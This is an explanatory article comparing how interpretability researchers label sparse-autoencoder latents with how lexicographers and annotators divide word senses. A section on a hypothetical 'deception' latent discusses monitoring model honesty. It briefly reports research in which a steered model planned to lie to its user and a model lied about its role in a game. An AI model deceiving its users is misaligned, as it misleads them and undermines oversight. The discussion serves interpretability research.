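# How finely to divide the meanings of a model's internal features

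## What is a model feature, and how does it get a label?

A feature is a unit of a neural network's internal activity that researchers treat as representing something, such as Arabic script or a bug in a piece of code. In the branch of AI research called interpretability, researchers look for features and try to work out from them why a model behaves as it does. They do this partly for safety, because a developer who could find the feature for deception might be able to monitor it while the model runs. Researchers usually give each feature a short label in ordinary language.

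Most features respond to texts that vary a good deal, so a person or program labeling a feature has to decide whether it has one meaning or several. Dictionary makers face the same decision about words, and builders of sense-tagged text have measured how well people agree on it. Granularity is how finely the meanings are divided, from a few broad ones (coarse) to many narrow ones (fine).

### Activations and neurons

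A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Current language models are mostly transformers, in which attention layers move information between tokens and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the information at each token separately. Both kinds of layer add their results to a running total called the residual stream. A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer, and it "fires" on a token when its activation is clearly above zero.

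*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes what an easily interpreted neuron would look like. Its activation is large on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and artificially raising that activation pushes the model's output towards blue things. Many neurons are much harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one in a small language model that fires on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A much-cited neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they call a feature with a single meaning monosemantic. Which term applies may depend on whether one counts the inputs that activate a neuron or the effects it then has.

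The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network with more things to represent than neurons can give each thing its own direction, a fixed pattern spread across many neurons, and let the directions overlap a little. The overlap does limited harm because few of the things are present at any one token. Each neuron is part of many patterns, so it appears to have many meanings.

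A neuron can also come to respond to unrelated inputs without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a toy example of a model with one neuron, which can only be on or off, and four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly after A and splits its probability evenly among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, and so favours a neuron that fires on two inputs, even if they have nothing in common. C would have worked as well as B.

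### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes the activations at one place in the model and rewrites them as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned set. Each unit of that set is a latent. (Many papers call latents "features", a word that also covers neurons.)

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the residual stream of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their encoder computes how strongly latent $i$ fires on an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$:

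$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

The dot product measures how well $\mathbf{x}$ matches the latent's learned weights, and $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ is a learned offset. ReLU turns negative results into zero, so a latent with a poor match stays silent. The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}$$

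Each latent adds its own direction, $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}$, in proportion to how strongly it fires. The number of latents, $F$, is the SAE width. Training adjusts all the weights to make this quantity small:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average over all } \mathbf{x} \text{ of } \Big( \underbrace{\|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}} + \underbrace{\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} \|\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}\|\, f_i(\mathbf{x})}_{\text{price of firing}} \Big)$$

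The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises every firing, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily, so the SAE does best by using few latents at a time. Each firing is multiplied by the length of its latent's direction because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the output, by shrinking the firings and lengthening the directions to compensate. Newer designs limit the active latents in other ways. Barez and colleagues explain that a top-k SAE keeps only the $k$ strongest latents on each token, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and sets anything below it to zero.

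The loss doesn't measure meaning, so training will tend to produce a single latent for two kinds of text if that gives the lowest loss. Latents are still much easier to interpret than neurons. Templeton and colleagues had a language model describe 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then use the descriptions to predict their activations on other text. The predictions were significantly better for the latents.

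Researchers choose the width before training. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token, and about 65% of the latents in the widest never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. A wider SAE often has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent, which is called feature splitting.

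### From firings to a label

Training produces numbered latents without labels, and there are too many for anyone to label by hand. In automated labelling, a language model writes the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source version of this procedure, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

They first run the model under study over ten million tokens of general text and record where and how strongly each latent fires. For each latent, they then collect 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, mark the tokens where it fires, and ask a second language model to describe concisely what the excerpts have in common. One latent fired on phrases such as "will return", "circle back" and "forced to retreat". Its label describes words for movement or change, often a return or a reversal. A million labels cost about $200 at the prices of the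 time.

The choice of excerpts affects the label because weak firings often look different from strong ones. Bricken and colleagues found that, for an Arabic script latent, only 25% of the tokens were Arabic script where it barely fired, compared with 98% where it fired strongly. A latent that Templeton and colleagues labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" fires most strongly on that bridge, and more weakly on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the strongest firings alone were short and specific but missed much of what the latent fired on more weakly, while labels written from firings of every strength were sometimes too broad to be useful. The sampling rule therefore tends to make the label coarser or finer before anyone considers how many meanings the latent has.

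The last step is to score the label. Paulo and colleagues test whether a judge, again a language model, can use the label to predict where the latent fires. In detection, the judge reads the label and a set of excerpts, and decides whether the latent fires anywhere in each excerpt. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpts are marked, and the judge decides whether the latent fired on those tokens. They tested each latent on 100 excerpts where it fires, drawn evenly from weak to strong activations, and 100 where it does not. A label that describes the right words but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Both scores agreed moderately well with human ratings of 81 labels, with a rank correlation of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection.

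Later work has made the procedure stricter. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate articles for writing and testing labels. It also adds harder negatives, which are excerpts where the latent is inactive but a similar latent fires. These can expose labels that are too broad but would easily pass a test against random text.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When the judge predicted a firing, it was right 85% of the time on average, but it found only 64% of the actual firings. The labels therefore seem to have been narrower than the latents they described.

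These scores have limits even as measures of prediction. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined stored fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled features. In those runs, excerpts with real firings are always cut so that the strongest firing falls on the ninth token. A rule that ignores the label reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, add that a network does not necessarily use a feature that a label describes well. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, criticise researchers for routinely conflating three questions about a latent: whether its firings form a recognisable pattern, whether anyone can describe the pattern, and whether the description predicts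 anything. Detection and fuzzing address the third question, but a good score does not show how many meanings the latent has.

### A latent labelled "deception"

Suppose an SAE contains a latent labelled "deception". Out of every 100 times it fires, 60 are on fiction about liars, 30 are on warnings about scams, and 10 are on false statements the model itself is writing. Does the latent have one meaning or three?

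There is a decent case for counting these as one meaning, because "somebody leads somebody else to believe a falsehood" fits nearly everything on the list. The case for three is that the model's own role differs. It may be following a story, passing on advice about fraud, or saying something untrue to a user. Templeton and colleagues warn against confusing knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. Even the single description does not quite fit, because some of the model's false statements will be honest mistakes.

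Evidence is mixed on whether the same latent fires both when a model reads about deception and when it deceives. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for secrecy and another for biding one's time. For both, the text that produces the strongest firing includes what look like lines of dialogue from stories. When the researchers forced the secrecy latent to five times its normal maximum, Claude planned to lie to the user. That hints that one latent serves for both reading about concealment and practising it, although five times the maximum is far outside ordinary operation. By contrast, *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that latents with the automated labels "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not fire in most of its examples of a model lying about its role in a game. The study is small and describes its findings as preliminary,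 but it gives reason to doubt that every latent with such a label fires when the model itself lies.

The label's score would not settle the question either. With the narrower label "stories about liars and warnings about scams", a perfect judge would recognise 90 of the 100 firings and reject all 100 other excerpts, for a detection score of 95%. The ten missed firings would be the model's own false statements, which matter most to an auditor of the model's honesty. In practice the score could be even higher, because labelling usually draws on general text, which may contain nothing the model wrote. Neither the labeller nor the judge would then see those ten firings.

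### Dividing units and dividing labels

The number of units an SAE produces depends on its width and sparsity. The number of meanings a label gives each unit depends on the labeller and its instructions. These two decisions are easy to confuse, but either can be coarse while the other is fine.

| | Coarse labels | Fine labels |
|---|---|---|
| One latent | "deception" | "liars in fiction; scam warnings; the model's own false statements" |
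| Three latents | "deception" on all three | "liars in fiction" on one, "scam warnings" on another, "the model's own false statements" on the last |

Rewriting the label of a single latent changes nothing inside the SAE. The latent still yields one number per token, and someone who sees it fire must read the text to learn which of the listed meanings applies. Three latents yield three numbers, which a monitor can track separately. Near-duplicate labels on separate latents are fairly common. For example, DeLeeuw and colleagues ran steering experiments on more than 100 latents related to deception.

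Templeton and colleagues found a latent that fired on a misspelt variable name in Python. It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not on a typo in English prose. It fired too on division by zero, array overflow and functions given the wrong type of input. They concluded that the latent represents a broad variety of errors in code. Interventions were consistent with this conclusion. Forcing the latent up made the model produce an error message for correct code, and forcing it down made the model continue as if a bug weren't there. This was lumping, which means treating varied uses as one meaning. A labeller who preferred splitting could have listed half a dozen kinds of error for the same latent from the same evidence.

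### Polysemous words and polysemantic features

Linguists call a word polysemous when its senses are related, as when "paper" means a material, a newspaper or a scholarly article. They call words homonyms when they share a form but have unrelated meanings, like "bank" for money and "bank" for rivers. In interpretability research, the similar term "polysemanticity" typically means that a neuron fires for clearly unrelated concepts, according to Bricken and colleagues. A neuron that fires for both cat faces and car fronts is therefore more like a homonym than a polysemous word.

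The "deception" latent is more like "paper". Its triggers differ but are clearly related, so Bricken and colleagues would probably call it monosemantic. Barez and colleagues' survey defines a neuron as polysemantic if it fires strongly for two distinct concepts and if intervening on those firings affects the behaviour associated with each. This definition doesn't mention whether the concepts are related. Applied to the latent, it depends on whether a lie in a novel and a lie to a user are distinct concepts. The survey defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts. Both "deception" and "scam warning" fit that description, so whoever applies the test has to decide how finely to divide concepts.

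## How do dictionary makers decide that a word has two senses?

Dictionary makers have to decide how finely to divide the meaning of every common word, and they often decide differently. *I don't believe in word senses* (Kilgarriff, 2008; first published in 1997) compared four dictionaries for English learners, all from 1995. Their editors disagreed about whether the beans someone plants and the beans someone cooks are beans in the same sense, and about whether a cottage and a host can be charming in the same sense.

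### Homonymy, polysemy and vagueness

Linguists usually treat homonyms, such as "coach" for a bus and "coach" for a sports instructor, as separate words. A polysemous word, such as "line" in "draw a line" and "wait in a line", is a single word with more than one sense. Falkum and Vicente, who give both examples, point out that speakers rarely have trouble telling which sense someone intends, although linguists have found polysemy very hard to describe.

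A word can also apply to varied things without having several senses. In *Sense individuation*, the linguist Dirk Geeraerts gives the example of "neighbour", which can refer to a man or a woman. Nobody who hears "our neighbour is leaving for a vacation" asks which sense of "neighbour" the speaker means, but somebody who hears "she is a plain girl" might well ask whether "plain" means ugly or unsophisticated. Geeraerts explains that "neighbour" is vague about sex, while "plain" is polysemous. "Vague" here means only that the word leaves something unspecified, not that its meaning has a blurred edge like the one between red and orange.

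When lexicographers choose between one sense and two, they are mostly choosing between vagueness and polysemy. The choice can be close, as it is for "knife". The 1995 COBUILD dictionary lists the weapon and the piece of cutlery separately, while the Longman dictionary gives a single sense, covering any bladed object, which accurately describes both. But a dinner guest with a penknife in his pocket and no knife beside his plate can truthfully say "I haven't got a knife", which suggests that the cutlery sense is at least partly distinct.

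### From corpus lines to a definition

Until the 1980s lexicographers worked from their own sense of the language and from large files of quotations. The COBUILD project then began to use a corpus, a very large computerised collection of texts, which let its editors see hundreds of ordinary uses of a word side by side. Kilgarriff describes the method that followed in four steps:

1. Call up a concordance, a display of every occurrence of the word with a line of context around it.
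2. Sort the lines into groups, so that the lines within a group have much in common and differ from those in other groups.
3. Work out what holds each group together, and regroup where necessary.
4. Write up the result in the compressed style of a dictionary definition.

A lexicographer sorts the lines into groups first, and may not know what criteria she is using. In the third step, she tries to work out what those criteria were, and she may get them wrong.

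Some uses of a word fit two senses. Rumshisky and Batiukova (2008), in *Polysemy in verbs*, prepared lists of senses for 20 English verbs by looking at the nouns that occur with each. "Launch" can mean propelling an object (a rocket, a torpedo) or beginning an undertaking (a campaign, an inquiry). Launching a ship fits both senses, because it can mean putting the ship into the water or starting it on an expedition. With "absorb", it was hard to know where to stop dividing. An editor can separate absorbing substances such as oil from absorbing energy such as heat, and both from absorbing a blow. Rumshisky and Batiukova call every such split arbitrary to some extent, but say that some points on the continuum stand out more than others.

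According to Kilgarriff's *Word Senses*, a use must be frequent enough and not too predictable from the word's other uses to get its own definition. Dictionaries mention that "turkey" can mean a kind of meat, but not that "warthog" can, because that use of "warthog" is rare and easy to work out. The use of "tangerine" for a colour is harder to predict, so it can be rarer and still be included. The meanings of homonyms can't be predicted from each other at all, so each only has to be about as common as other rare words in the dictionary.

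Kilgarriff applied the rule to "handbag", which the Longman dictionary defines as a small bag that women use to carry money and personal things. The British National Corpus, a collection of texts chosen to represent standard English, had 715 examples of the word, and about 97% fitted the definition. In several of the others, a handbag was a weapon, often Margaret Thatcher's. A football manager described a scuffle between players as "handbags at 10 paces". "Briefcases at ten paces" would not mean the same thing, although a briefcase would work just as well as a weapon, so the association belongs to the word and not only to the object. Two music journalists used "handbag" for a style of dance music, which no reader could have guessed from the definition.

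Both uses could count as senses, but the dictionaries listed neither. The music sense was too rare. The weapon sense was more common, but a handbag swung at a mugger is still a small bag for money and personal things, so an editor short of space could leave the definition unchanged.

### Readers, space and sales

*The Oxford Guide to Practical Lexicography*, a textbook by Sue Atkins and Michael Rundell, recommends working in two stages. One set of editors analyses the corpus and records the findings in a database, then another selects what suits the readers of a particular dictionary. According to de Schryver's *An Analysis of The Oxford Guide to Practical Lexicography* (2008), the book recommends making the database entry at least two or three times as long as the published one. "Coffee", for example, would normally have three senses in the database: the substance, a cup of it, and a type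 of it. How many of these are published depends on the type of dictionary. Atkins and Rundell describe the senses in a dictionary as lexicographers' "attempts to impose some order on this babel", where "babel" refers to the endless variety of actual uses.

Editors also change their minds. De Schryver points out that the first edition of Macmillan's learners' dictionary, in 2002, made "strike gold" part of the thirteenth sense of "strike". The second edition, in 2007, moved it to a separate block of phrases.

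Commercial pressure also affects how lexicographers divide senses. An editor may have twenty minutes for an entry. Publishers and buyers expect a list of numbered meanings, and research on how people use dictionaries found that settling family arguments was one of the main uses. A dictionary that described a meaning as variable or dependent on context would settle few arguments, so lexicographers are under pressure to present separate senses with clear boundaries, whether or not they think the word has them. However, Kilgarriff wrote in a mailing-list message, *on the meaning of 'word sense'*, that lexicographers do aim for senses that don't overlap but give up that aim when a word's meanings can't be separated that way.

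Lexicographers call colleagues who prefer few broad senses lumpers and those who prefer many narrow ones splitters. In *Do Word Meanings Exist?*, written after more than thirty years of editing dictionaries, Hanks (2000) attributed the difference largely to marketing rather than temperament. He also thought the work encourages splitting, because when a new quotation doesn't fit the existing definitions, editors naturally add another and less often ask whether they could widen an existing one. *Mapping Meaning onto Use* attributes many of the multiple senses in dictionaries to a failure to find the right level of generalisation, or to mistaking a difference in context for a difference in meaning. Kilgarriff is less critical, saying that when lexicographers lump or split senses, the opposite decision would frequently have been just as valid.

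### Tests for a second sense

Linguists and philosophers have looked for tests that don't depend on the editor's judgment. The philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in 1960 that a word has two senses if it can be clearly true and clearly false of the same thing at once. Geeraerts illustrates this with a brand of fortified wine: "Sandeman is a port (in a bottle), but not a port (with ships)." The sentence is true, so "port" has at least two senses.

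The identity test uses phrases such as "so did", which stand in for words that the speaker would otherwise repeat in the same sense. *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them*, by Zwicky and Sadock, discusses the example "I called her a cab, and so did George." Calling her a cab can mean ordering a taxi for her or telling her that she is one. Listeners accept the sentence only if both people did the same thing, and a mixed reading works only as a joke. By contrast, in Kilgarriff's example "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick," Tom may have raised his left hand and Dick his right. Nobody finds that sentence odd, so "hand" is vague between left and right.

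A related test is to check for zeugma, the odd effect of using one word in two senses at once. "The newspaper costs 25p and sacked all its staff" sounds odd because it is a copy that costs 25p and a company that sacks people. This suggests that "newspaper" has separate senses for the copy and the company.

An older test, which goes back to Aristotle, is to count how many definitions a word needs, where each definition is as general as possible while still distinguishing the word from others. For "port", the definition "sweet fortified wine from Portugal" covers both vintage and blended port, so the difference between those two doesn't create a second sense. The only definition that would cover both the wine and the harbour is something like "thing", which doesn't distinguish port from anything else, so the word needs two definitions.

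### Why the tests don't settle it

Geeraerts (1993), in *Vagueness's puzzles, polysemy's vagaries*, argued that these tests contradict one another and that each also contradicts itself when the context changes.

The first problem appears with "dog", which can mean any member of the species or only a male. The word has one sense by Aristotle's test, because one general definition covers every dog, including the males. It has two by Quine's test, because a speaker can say of a female called Lady that she "is a dog, but not a dog". Zwicky and Sadock had already noticed that the identity test doesn't help here. If I saw a male dog and Harold saw a female, "I saw a dog, and so did Harold" is true. This doesn't show that listeners are mixing two senses, because the sentence is true if "dog" has its general meaning both times. The same difficulty arises whenever one possible sense includes the other.

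The result of the "so did" test can depend on context. George Lakoff used the test to argue that "hit" has an intentional and an unintentional sense, because "John hit the wall and so did Fred" seemed wrong if John meant to do it and Fred didn't. Two later writers imagined John tripping over his vacuum cleaner and hitting his head on the wall, and Fred then doing it on purpose to make fun of him. The sentence is fine in that setting. One could reply that Lakoff picked a bad example and that "hit" was vague all along.

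That reply is less convincing for another of Geeraerts's examples. "Judy's dissertation is thought provoking and yellowed with age" is odd, which suggests separate senses for the contents and the paper. But "Judy's dissertation is still thought provoking though yellowed with age" is natural, and it differs from the first sentence only in its connecting words. Similarly, the sentence about 25p and the newspaper's staff is odd, but "The newspaper has decided to change its size" is fine, even though a company makes the decision and the printed copies change.

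The linguist Alan Cruse found a series of such cases with "like". John can like blondes and racehorses, racehorses and fast cars, cars and elegant clothes, and so on through aftershave and vintage port to marshmallows. Each pair in the series sounds normal, but "John likes blondes and marshmallows" sounds odd. If two things that pass the test together always involved the same sense of "like", blondes and marshmallows would have to involve the same sense too. Cruse concluded that it is meaningless to ask how many senses "like" has.

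Kilgarriff's complaint is more practical. People who propose a test usually demonstrate it on one obvious case of two senses and one obvious case of one sense, where nobody needs it. In doubtful cases it often can't be applied. "John ate the apple" and "John ate" have different grammar, so no natural "so did" sentence can combine them. Where a test sentence is possible, a more ingenious investigator can often find a context that makes the mixed reading acceptable, and the result then depends partly on the investigator's ingenuity. Kilgarriff also found no careful study of whether different people give the same answers, or whether one person gives the same answer for different sentences. (Researchers have since measured agreement on dictionary senses much more thoroughly than agreement on these tests.)

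Linguists now have better evidence than invented sentences. They run experiments on readers, study the objects to which people apply a word, and compare contexts statistically across a corpus. Geeraerts doubts that these methods will produce a single answer, because he thinks each resembles one of the old tests, so they too may group the same uses in different ways.

### Groupings made for a purpose

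Kilgarriff concluded that the basic units of language are the individual occurrences of a word, not its senses. A sense is a group of occurrences that somebody has put together for some reason. Two uses have the same sense in a given dictionary if its lexicographer would have grouped them together. He argued that word senses exist only relative to a purpose, which determines which differences are worth marking. For example, a 1990s dictionary for music journalists would have listed "handbag" as a style of music, while a general dictionary had good reason to leave that sense out, and neither would have been mistaken about English.

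He also thought that numbering the senses hides the uses that fall between them. "Generous" applies to donations, people and helpings of food. Numbering these senses 1, 2 and 3 makes them look separate, as if no use could fall between two of them. "Sanction" can mean a punishment or an official approval, and a use can fall between the two even though they are close to opposites. In a passage about religion as an engine of "vindication, enforcement, sanction, and perpetuation" of other institutions, the neighboring words "vindication" and "enforcement" suggest both meanings, and a reader can take "sanction" simply as a kind of control.

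Although Hanks agreed that numbered lists give a false picture, he answered the question in his title with "Yes, but". He held that a meaning is an event that occurs when a speaker uses a word to a listener, and that a word in a dictionary has only a meaning potential, a set of components that different contexts activate. For the financial "bank", the components include being an institution, being a large building, storage, safekeeping and money. "The bank defended the terms of the agreement" involves the institution, and an assault in a bank doorway involves the building. A blood bank involves storage and safekeeping but no money. No component has to be present in every use, so one set can cover uses that would otherwise need several definitions.

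A component of a word's meaning can also be available without mattering. Whether a river bank slopes doesn't matter when Adam sits on it among the bulrushes, but it matters a lot if he then slips down it into the water. An editor who split "bank" into sloping and level senses would have to assign the sentence about Adam sitting to one of them, although its writer and readers had no reason to choose.

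Hanks looked for recurring patterns of use to find out which components of a word's meaning apply in a given context. "Climb" typically combines clambering with going up, but when a phrase of direction follows it, as in "I climbed into the back seat", only the clambering remains. When a person checks baggage into a form of transport, "check" involves handing something over as well as inspecting it. Hanks helped develop this approach into a method called Corpus Pattern Analysis, which records the typical patterns of each word. The patterns can be finer than senses. Rumshisky and Batiukova note that "doctors treat patients" and "doctors treat diseases" are two patterns for one medical sense of "treat". The distinction is still useful, because successful treatment eliminates only the disease.

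Hanks's scheme handles overlapping uses better than a numbered list does, but someone still has to decide how finely to divide a meaning, such as whether storage and safekeeping are two components or one. Hanks conceded that it isn't always clear which components a context activates.

### The case for real senses

On either account, "bank" is still two words with the same spelling. They have separate histories and appear near different words, one near "loans" and "managers" and the other near "rivers" and "wild flowers". Hanks examined a random sample of 1,000 uses of the noun and found none in which the riverside and the financial institution were equally plausible. Kilgarriff accepted that homonyms are a limiting case. Almost anyone interested in a sentence containing "pike" has reason to care whether it is about a fish or a weapon. Someone who believes senses are real can fairly answer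 that if every purpose leads to the same division, the division doesn't depend on the purpose.

This argument doesn't apply to related senses, but one based on what speakers know may. "Corn" once covered every kind of grain, and came to mean wheat in England, oats in Scotland and maize in the United States. At first, people need context to understand such a meaning. Geeraerts counts it as established once they understand it without context. That is a fact about a community of speakers, and it would hold even if nobody wrote a dictionary. In his later work, Kilgarriff allowed something similar for individuals. He counted a meaning as part of a speaker's vocabulary if she remembers something specific about it that she couldn't infer from the word's other meanings. An editor has no say in what she remembers, but still decides which of these meanings to print.

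The failure of the tests doesn't prove that words have no distinct senses. Zwicky and Sadock could explain exactly why the identity test gives no useful result for "dog", and a test that fails in some cases for a known reason may be reliable in others. Someone who believes in distinct senses needs the tests to work only in clear cases like "port". Kilgarriff agreed that the identity test works tolerably well there, but he wanted it to settle the unclear cases, which is much harder.

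The most direct evidence comes from experiments on priming. People who have just heard "doctor" are quicker to recognise "nurse" as a word. Hearing "bank" on its own speeds up recognition of both "river" and "money" for a second or two. If the context fits only one meaning, the effect on the word related to the other meaning disappears within about 200 milliseconds. Listeners thus seem to have two meanings available and to drop one, without relying on a dictionary's list of senses.

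Related senses behave differently. In 1992 the psychologist John Williams tested adjectives such as "firm", which can mean solid or strict. In a context about solidity, "firm" did not speed up people's responses to "strict", but in a context about strictness it still sped up their responses to "solid". The central meaning seems to have stayed active even when the other was intended. Both meanings affected responses, but they did not act as two independent entries. The results also varied a good deal across words and people, and Kilgarriff thought the method would never be practical for counting the senses of a large vocabulary.

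## Do annotators agree more when word senses are broader?

Annotators usually agree more when word senses are broader, provided that the broader senses combine the ones they were confusing. The evidence comes from projects that build sense-tagged text, in which annotators label each use of a word with a numbered sense from a sense inventory, a fixed list of dictionary senses for each word. Computational linguists use this text to train and test programs for word sense disambiguation, the task of picking the sense a word has in a given sentence. At least two annotators usually tag the same sentences independently so that the project can measure how often they agree.

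Most of these projects took their word senses from WordNet, an electronic dictionary from Princeton University that divides meanings finely. It lists eight senses for the verb "control" and, on average, more than eight for each of the 50 most common English nouns.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of uses to which two annotators give the same sense. It flatters schemes with few senses, because even annotators who guess will often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

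$$\kappa = \frac{P_a - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_a$ is the raw agreement. $P_e$ is the agreement expected if both annotators assigned senses at random but used each sense as often as they actually did. To find it, one multiplies the two annotators' rates for each sense and adds up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. Researchers often treat 0.8 as good.

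Suppose two annotators tag 100 uses of a word that has two similar senses, A1 and A2, and a third sense, B.

| | Second annotator: A1 | Second annotator: A2 | Second annotator: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: A1 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| First annotator: A2 | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| First annotator: B | 0 | 0 | 30 |

They agree on 80 uses, so raw agreement is 80%. Each assigns A1 35 times, A2 35 times and B 30 times, so chance agreement is 0.35² + 0.35² + 0.30² = 0.335. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.335) / (1 − 0.335), or 0.70.

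If the project merges A1 with A2, two senses remain, all 20 disagreements disappear, and kappa rises to 1.0. Merging A2 with B also leaves two senses, but all 20 disagreements remain because they were all between A1 and A2. Raw agreement stays at 80%, while chance agreement rises to 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545, so kappa falls to 0.56.

### Merging senses until annotators agree

In *A Case Study on Inter-Annotator Agreement for Word Sense Disambiguation*, Ng, Lim and Foo (1999) compared the WordNet senses that two groups had separately assigned to words in the same 30,315 sentences. This unusually large sample covered 191 common nouns and verbs. The groups chose the same sense in 57% of the sentences, and kappa averaged only 0.317 across the words.

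Ng and colleagues then wrote a program to merge senses. For each word, it tried merging every pair of senses, kept the merge that gave the highest kappa, and repeated this until kappa reached 0.8. The noun "change" started with raw agreement of 38% and a kappa of −0.09, slightly worse than chance. The program reduced the word's seven senses to two, one for alterations and one for coins and money handed back after a purchase. With those two senses, the groups agreed on all 111 sentences.

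For 95 of the words, the program reached a kappa of 0.8 with at least two senses left. The 53 nouns among them went from an average of 7.6 senses to 4.0, and their average kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.86. For the other 96 words, the program reached the target only by merging all their senses into one. Those words accounted for 16,374 of the sentences, more than half the total. With only one sense, annotators always agree, and kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. Because the program merges one pair of senses at a time, it may have missed a reliable division for some of these words.

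Even the 95 successes need some caution, because the program chose its groups using the same disagreements it was supposed to remove. Brown, Rood and Palmer (2010) pointed out in *Number or Nuance* that nobody had tagged any text with the merged senses, and that annotators who tried might have agreed less than the figures suggest.

### Grouping senses in advance

A fairer test is to group the senses without looking at the tagged sentences. In *Making fine-grained and coarse-grained sense distinctions, both manually and automatically*, Palmer, Dang and Fellbaum (2007) grouped the senses of 29 verbs this way. The verbs came from Senseval, a series of competitions for disambiguation programs.

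Agreement had varied a lot between the competitions. In Senseval-1, professional lexicographers used the Hector dictionary, discussed confusing entries before the final tagging, and agreed on more than 80% of uses. In Senseval-2, linguistically trained annotators using WordNet agreed on 71% of the verbs and 85% of the nouns and adjectives. Senseval-3 collected its tags through a website to save money, and agreement on single words fell to 62.8%. Palmer and colleagues had their own annotators retag part of the Senseval-1 material. Those annotators agreed on about 80% of it, so the annotators were probably not the reason for the low agreement on the Senseval-2 verbs. Palmer and colleagues blamed the number of senses, since those verbs averaged 16.3 senses each and the Senseval-1 verbs only 7.8.

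Two people then independently grouped the senses of each verb, considering both grammar and meaning, and a third resolved their disagreements. For instance, WordNet has separate senses of "play" for playing on an instrument, playing a melody and playing an instrument, but they put these in one group because all three can describe the same event.

When Palmer and colleagues rescored the existing tags by group, agreement on the verbs rose from 71% to 82%. When they assigned senses at random to the same number of groups, it rose only to 74%, so most of the gain came from the choice of senses to merge. Most of the people who made the groups had also tagged sentences, so they may have remembered which senses were difficult. In a later experiment, annotators tagged text directly with an improved set of groups and agreed on 86% of uses, which partly answers the objection to Ng and colleagues' method.

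Annotators disagreed for several reasons, one of which was that some definitions overlap. WordNet has one sense of "develop" for creating products or mental and artistic creations, and another for creating something, such as a theory, by a mental act. "Develop a better way to introduce crystallography techniques" fits both. Three other sentences were about cancer tumours, and the annotators had to decide whether a tumour arises spontaneously, like a religious movement, or grows naturally, like a flower. Reading the sentences more closely wouldn't have settled that. On a sample of 50 sentences with "develop", the annotators' tags matched the adjudicated answer 66% of the time when compared by sense and 90% when compared by group.

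### Borrowed groups and a 90% target

Navigli (2006), in *Meaningful Clustering of Senses Helps Boost Word Sense Disambiguation Performance*, used a program to match each WordNet sense to the closest main sense in the *Oxford Dictionary of English*, then merged those with the same match. This reduced the total number of senses for words with more than one sense from 60,302 to 40,079, although about 22% of the matches were wrong.

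Navigli measured the effect of merging senses on disambiguation programs rather than on people. The best program in Senseval-3 scored 65% with the original senses and 78% with the merged ones. Random guessing improved even more, from 34% to 50%. Always choosing the sense listed first scored 62.4% with the original senses and 76.9% with the merged ones. The best program's lead over that rule shrank from 2.8 points to 1.0, so its higher score came mostly from an easier test.

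*OntoNotes* (Hovy, Marcus and colleagues, 2006) describes a large collection of text annotated for several aspects of meaning, which uses word senses only if annotators agree on them often enough. For each word, a linguist groups the WordNet senses and writes criteria for telling the groups apart, and two people then tag 50 sentences. If they agree on fewer than 90%, the linguist revises the groups. For "drive", one group covers driving a truck and driving to school, another covers hitting a golf ball, and a third covers forcing something into a position or state, such as driving someone mad, driving back invaders or driving a nail. Annotators worked at least three times faster with these groups than with the original WordNet senses.

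The rule had an exception, because the project used the third version of a grouping whatever its score. By 2009 the project had about 2,000 verbs with agreement of at least 87%. These figures show that linguists can usually write senses that people agree on if they can keep revising them, but not that English words naturally have senses that broad, because the project chose the breadth to meet the target.

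### Too many senses, or senses too close together?

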